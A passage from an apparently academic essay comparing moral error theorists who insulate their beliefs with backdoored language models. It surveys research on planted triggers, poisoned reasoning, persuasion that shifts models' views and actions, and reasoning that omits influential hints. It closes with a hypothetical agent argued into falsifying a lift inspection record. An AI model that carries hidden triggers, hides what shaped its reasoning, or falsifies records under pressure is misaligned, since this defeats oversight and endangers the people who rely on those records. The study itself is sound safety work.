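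However, that model is supposed to switch as soon as the aside appears, whereas Errol must *not* switch when a friend watching the news remarks that nothing is really wrong. His trigger is a philosophical question asked when nothing practical or upsetting is involved, and recognizing that takes judgment. A belief can still be confined to a subject, but the need for judgment weakens the claim that this happens easily, since Errol has to find the boundary again in conversations unlike any he has had before.

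### Beliefs that contradict each other

An error theorist may feel some strain in believing both that nothing is wrong and that hiding the fault is wrong, because the two beliefs contradict each other. The model's answers to Michael in German don't contradict what it tells Alice in English, so it is under no comparable pressure to reconcile them. This makes the German-speaking model a poor example of what Errol has to do.

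Other models are better examples. One used a false law of gravity to solve problems but rejected the same law when criticizing a text, and the tagged-claim experiment produced a model that accepts a claim or its denial depending on the prompt. One set of weights can evidently produce incompatible answers. The answers may not even need to be stored separately, since the single list of numbers in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* changed the model's behavior on only some prompts, although training added it to every prompt. The computations behind two contradictory answers conflict only if the model works out both together and has to choose between them.

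The same may be true of people who have not noticed that their beliefs conflict. Lewis could use two incompatible pictures of Princeton as long as he overlooked the conflict, but Errol had noticed his and written a dissertation about it. Only this difference threatens even the weakest conclusion. Contradictory answers can clearly be confined, but the case that contradictory beliefs can be too depends on whether models such as the one with tagged claims really believe what they say, and tests of that gave mixed results.

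### A trigger that questions nothing

The seminar is a more critical context than everyday life, in Joyce's sense, because Errol questions his everyday beliefs there. Each visit therefore gives him a reason to revise them. A conversation with Michael gives the model no such reason to answer Alice differently, because nothing about the name Michael calls English into question.

An error theorist's everyday emotions can also affect what she believes in the seminar. Jaquet and Naar imagine Maria, an emotional person who accepts error theory but is so often overcome by guilt, pity or indignation that she starts to express doubts about it. She may doubt it only while the feeling lasts and accept it again once she has calmed down. Or she may still doubt it when she thinks critically, because she takes her emotions as possible evidence against the theory. In that case she is changing her mind, and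 Jaquet and Naar see nothing wrong with that. In a backdoored model, by contrast, neither of the two behaviours counts as evidence against the other.

A defender of the comparison could build the questioning into the training. In some of the seminar examples, a user would paste in the model's earlier advice about the faulty brakes and ask whether it was true. The model would explain why, on error theory, it was not, and would then give the next seller the same advice as before. But the model could do this easily because a conversation does not change its weights, whereas Errol remembers what he concluded in the seminar after he leaves. A fairer test would keep training the model on its own seminar transcripts and check whether its everyday advice changed. Without such a test, the evidence that confinement lasts does not cover a belief that is repeatedly criticized.

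### A division that someone has to maintain

In the experiments by Clarke and colleagues, training on contrasting examples fixed the boundary, which then stayed in place without further effort. On Machuca's account, however, a conservationist's insulation lasts only as long as they avoid attending to the error theory in ordinary contexts.

Olson objects that fictionalists have to guard against slipping from make-belief into belief, which seems to require occasional reminders that morality is a fiction. But Olson thinks make-belief can strengthen self-control only while those reminders are out of mind. Someone who suppresses them while practising moral habits every day is likely to end up believing in morality.

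Jaquet and Naar restate this as a dilemma. A make-believer who never remembers error theory may drift into moral belief, like a smoker who has decided to quit but lights a cigarette out of habit. One who does remember it may lose the motivation to make sacrifices, and may then have to strengthen the moral attitude until it becomes a belief.

Jaquet and Naar illustrate the drift with Bob, who writes a philosophy thesis in favour of error theory, becomes an accountant and never thinks about philosophy again. They say it is an entirely empirical matter whether he still accepts the theory twenty years later, since people can lose commitments that they never reaffirm. They do not think this harms fictionalism, because the error theorist they have in mind cares about what the theory means for life with other people and so keeps returning to it.

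Conservationists cannot use this answer as easily, because a person who keeps wondering how error theory should affect their friendships is thinking about it in the contexts where Olson wants it out of mind. Errol has to do enough metaethics to avoid becoming Bob, but he has to do all of it in the seminar.

People forget what they do not use, whereas a model left on a disk for twenty years loses nothing. Models may still need upkeep when they are trained further, which is the nearest thing they have to Bob's years in accountancy. Further training suppressed several of the backdoors in the sleeper-agent replication. But the persistence experiments measure only interference from new learning, and Bob would lose his belief through disuse. They are therefore weaker evidence that confinement lasts in people than that it lasts in models.

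### Long reasoning and memory

Many current models reason at length before they answer, and some products keep notes from one conversation to the next. Either could bring arguments from the seminar into everyday decisions. A model deciding what to tell the seller might recall Mackie's arguments while reasoning, or find them in its notes.

Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, studied backdoors in a model's reasoning. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on examples in which the reasoning about certain mathematics problems switched to a different problem. With the most such examples, the switch appeared in 64% of the model's reasoning on test problems but in only 14% of its answers. Foerster and colleagues give two explanations for the difference. The model often detected a problem in its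 reasoning and returned to a better line of thought. It also tended to revert to its usual logic at the marker that separates the reasoning from the answer.

This is mildly encouraging for conservationists, because it suggests that a thought can appear in a model's reasoning without controlling what the model does. But the training examples altered the reasoning and not the final answers, so it is not very surprising that most answers stayed normal. The planted detours were also mistakes that a good mathematician would reject. An error-theoretic model, however, accepts Mackie's arguments, so more careful reasoning might lead it towards them.

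Accumulated conversation looks more dangerous. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and about whether to comply with unsafe requests. The models then spent ten rounds either debating the matter with another model or listening to one that tried to persuade them, before answering the same questions again. The researchers also compared the models' actions before and after, mostly by which software tools they chose. The table gives the percentage of stated views and of actions that changed. The persuasion figures are for a persuader that relied on information.

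| Model | Views, after debate | Actions, after debate | Views, after persuasion | Actions, after persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 24.4% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 37.8% | 25.0% |

A model can answer the same question differently by chance, but chance probably explains little of this. When GPT-5 did background research between two rounds of political questions, only 1.7% of its stated views changed. The tested models date from 2025, and later ones may be steadier. None of the tested models had been trained to keep a belief in one context, so the results show how far arguments carry over by default.

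Without memory, a model starts each new conversation from the same weights, so the effect of the argument disappears. Errol never has this insulation, because he still remembers his seminars in the evening, and a model with memory loses it too. A developer could keep notes from philosophical conversations out of everyday ones, but then the developer would be maintaining the division. The weakest conclusion still holds, because a division that depends on forgetting every conversation is still a division. The other two conclusions are harder to defend, at least for models that remember.

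### Whether a model can describe its own trigger

Errol could explain to Rachel that he believes one thing at work and another at home, but a backdoored model usually could not explain such a difference in its own beliefs.

Models can sometimes describe a policy they learned only from examples, according to studies cited in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026). In that paper's own experiments, accurate self-reports appeared abruptly, long after the behaviour did. Triggers are harder to report. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in two small models and asked them to name their triggers. Each model could make up to 200 guesses per prompt, and the researchers scored its best guess from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the real trigger.

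After ordinary fine-tuning, both models scored 0. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the "reversal curse", in which models that have learned a fact in one direction tend to miss it in the other. The models had learned that the trigger leads to the behaviour, but not that the behaviour comes from the trigger. Adding reversed examples raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.042, although earlier work had more success with larger models and simpler backdoors. Adding a stage of reinforcement learning worked much better, and the models suddenly began to name their triggers within a few training steps. But that stage rewarded guesses that set off the backdoor, so the models may have found their triggers by trial and error instead of reporting something they already knew.

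A different approach adds an adapter that makes a model describe itself. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues trained one adapter across hundreds of models with known behaviours. Without an adapter, Qwen3 models of every size described what they had learned less than 10% of the time. With one, the smallest model did so 37.7% of the time and the largest 77.3%. The researchers also tried the method on nine models that complied with harmful requests written in a cipher. The adapter often revealed the compliance but never mentioned the cipher, perhaps because the cipher's name had appeared only in users' messages, which the models never learned to write.

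Kutsyk and Zieliński, who trained a separate adapter for each model, got at least some correct reports of all seven hidden behaviours they tested. But they scored only whether a report described the behaviour correctly, and the conditions in the reports were often made up. A report could be right that the model switches to French but wrong that it does so when someone greets it in Spanish. Kutsyk and Zieliński also cite evidence that models describe their own behaviour less accurately when it is hidden behind a narrow trigger.

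A model's account of itself can also depend on the context in which it is asked. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), models' reports about their honesty matched their behaviour even in separate sessions. Their reports about sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, matched their behaviour only within the same session, where the report seems to have primed the behaviour. An error-theoretic model should therefore describe its division in one conversation and show it in another.

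The comparison can survive some of these objections. Human reports are not obviously more reliable, since people who deceive themselves may not describe their self-deception accurately. Machuca grants that mild insulation occurs only if one believes what conservationists report about their own self-deception. A developer could also teach a model about its own boundary by including accurate descriptions of it in the training data.

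On Machuca's account, a conservationist decides to insulate moral beliefs because they are useful. A model that cannot report where its boundary lies has made no such decision. If gates of this kind turned out to form in many models during ordinary training, that would show that divisions arise easily, but not that Errol could easily create one on purpose.

### Lasting is not the same as being justified

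Even if Errol kept his two beliefs apart for forty years, as neatly as the model keeps German for Michael, that would not settle whether he should have. Machuca says that conservationism can be read as recommending a restricted form of irrationality, and calls it a paradigmatic case of self-deception, because the conservationist holds on to beliefs known to be false for their benefits. Persistence does not answer that charge, since a prejudice can last for forty years too.

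Conservationists can reply that their advice was always prudential, and that a slightly irrational belief may be worth having. Evidence about models has some bearing on the harm such a belief might do, including the general weakening of the intellect that Joyce fears. Dubiński and colleagues gave the GPT-4o model they had trained on 20% poisonous recipes a standard test of truthfulness that did not mention fish, and it did as well as the original. Models whose misalignment was not confined to a context had dropped to 47.4% on the same test. So a confined fault need not damage everything else, although the fault here was a tendency to cause harm rather than a contradiction in the model's beliefs.

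Errol is not lying if he tells Rachel that the murders were wrong and believes it as he speaks. But Rachel might still feel misled if she learned that he had arranged to believe it because the belief was useful. With a model, the developer makes the arrangement, and people asking for everyday advice would not know about it unless the developer told them.

A policy of looking away is also somewhat unwise. When discussing Maria, Jaquet and Naar remark that error theorists should presumably not avoid considerations that might change their minds. Conservationists spend most of the day avoiding a consideration they already accept.

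These differences don't weaken the three conclusions, which are about what can happen, but they mean we can't infer Olson's recommendation from any of them.

### An agent asked to falsify a record

Suppose a lift maintenance company uses an error-theoretic agent to keep its inspection records. A manager asks the agent to enter last Tuesday as the date of an inspection that nobody carried out. The agent says this would be wrong and offers to book an inspection. The manager replies that the agent accepts error theory, according to which nothing is wrong, so entering the date isn't wrong either.

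Jaquet and Naar's character Frank argues with himself in much the same way. He is tempted to steal some money, searches desperately for a reason to do it, and settles on the thought that no act is really wrong. Jaquet and Naar introduce him as someone whose make-belief is too weak to restrain him. They reply that make-belief can be weak but need not be, and that some training might strengthen it.

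The manager is right that error theory implies that it is not the case that entering the date is wrong. But it does not follow that the agent has any reason to enter it, and the agent still has reasons not to, since the lift may be unsafe and the false entry may be illegal. Frank makes the same mistake when he treats the lack of a moral objection as a conclusive reason to steal.

If the agent's training worked as Olson would want, it keeps saying that the entry would be wrong, because someone is asking it to act. A fictionalist agent might admit that nothing is wrong, strictly speaking, but still refuse. An agent whose gate responds to philosophical vocabulary might agree with the manager and enter the date.

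The manager may also keep arguing. When Geng and colleagues varied the length of the persuasion, stated views changed early, while actions changed more as the conversation went on. The agent might therefore concede after two rounds that nothing is wrong and still not falsify the record. For a conservationist, the division has already failed by then, though the people who use the lift have lost nothing yet. After ten rounds, the agent might falsify the record as well. In the debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions more often than its stated views, so a company that checked only what the agent said about falsifying records could miss the problem.

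Reading the agent's reasoning would give only limited evidence of whether Mackie's argument influenced its decision. The agent could go through the whole argument and then refuse, or leave the argument out even though it had influenced the decision. Foerster and colleagues cite a study in which researchers hid hints in prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet left influential hints out of its written reasoning in 59% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 81%. If the agent keeps notes, they could also still contain a record of its agreement with the manager the next morning, when somebody else asks it to alter a date.

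Perhaps the agent's best reply is that it will not enter the date and that error theory is a good subject for another conversation. To give that reply for the right reason, the agent would have to know that it treats the two kinds of conversation differently, and models with gated behaviours can seldom describe such differences without special training. A person who gave the same reply would be thinking about error theory while making a practical decision, and on Machuca's account that is when the insulation stops working. The refusal would be safer if the agent also based it on the danger to the passengers.
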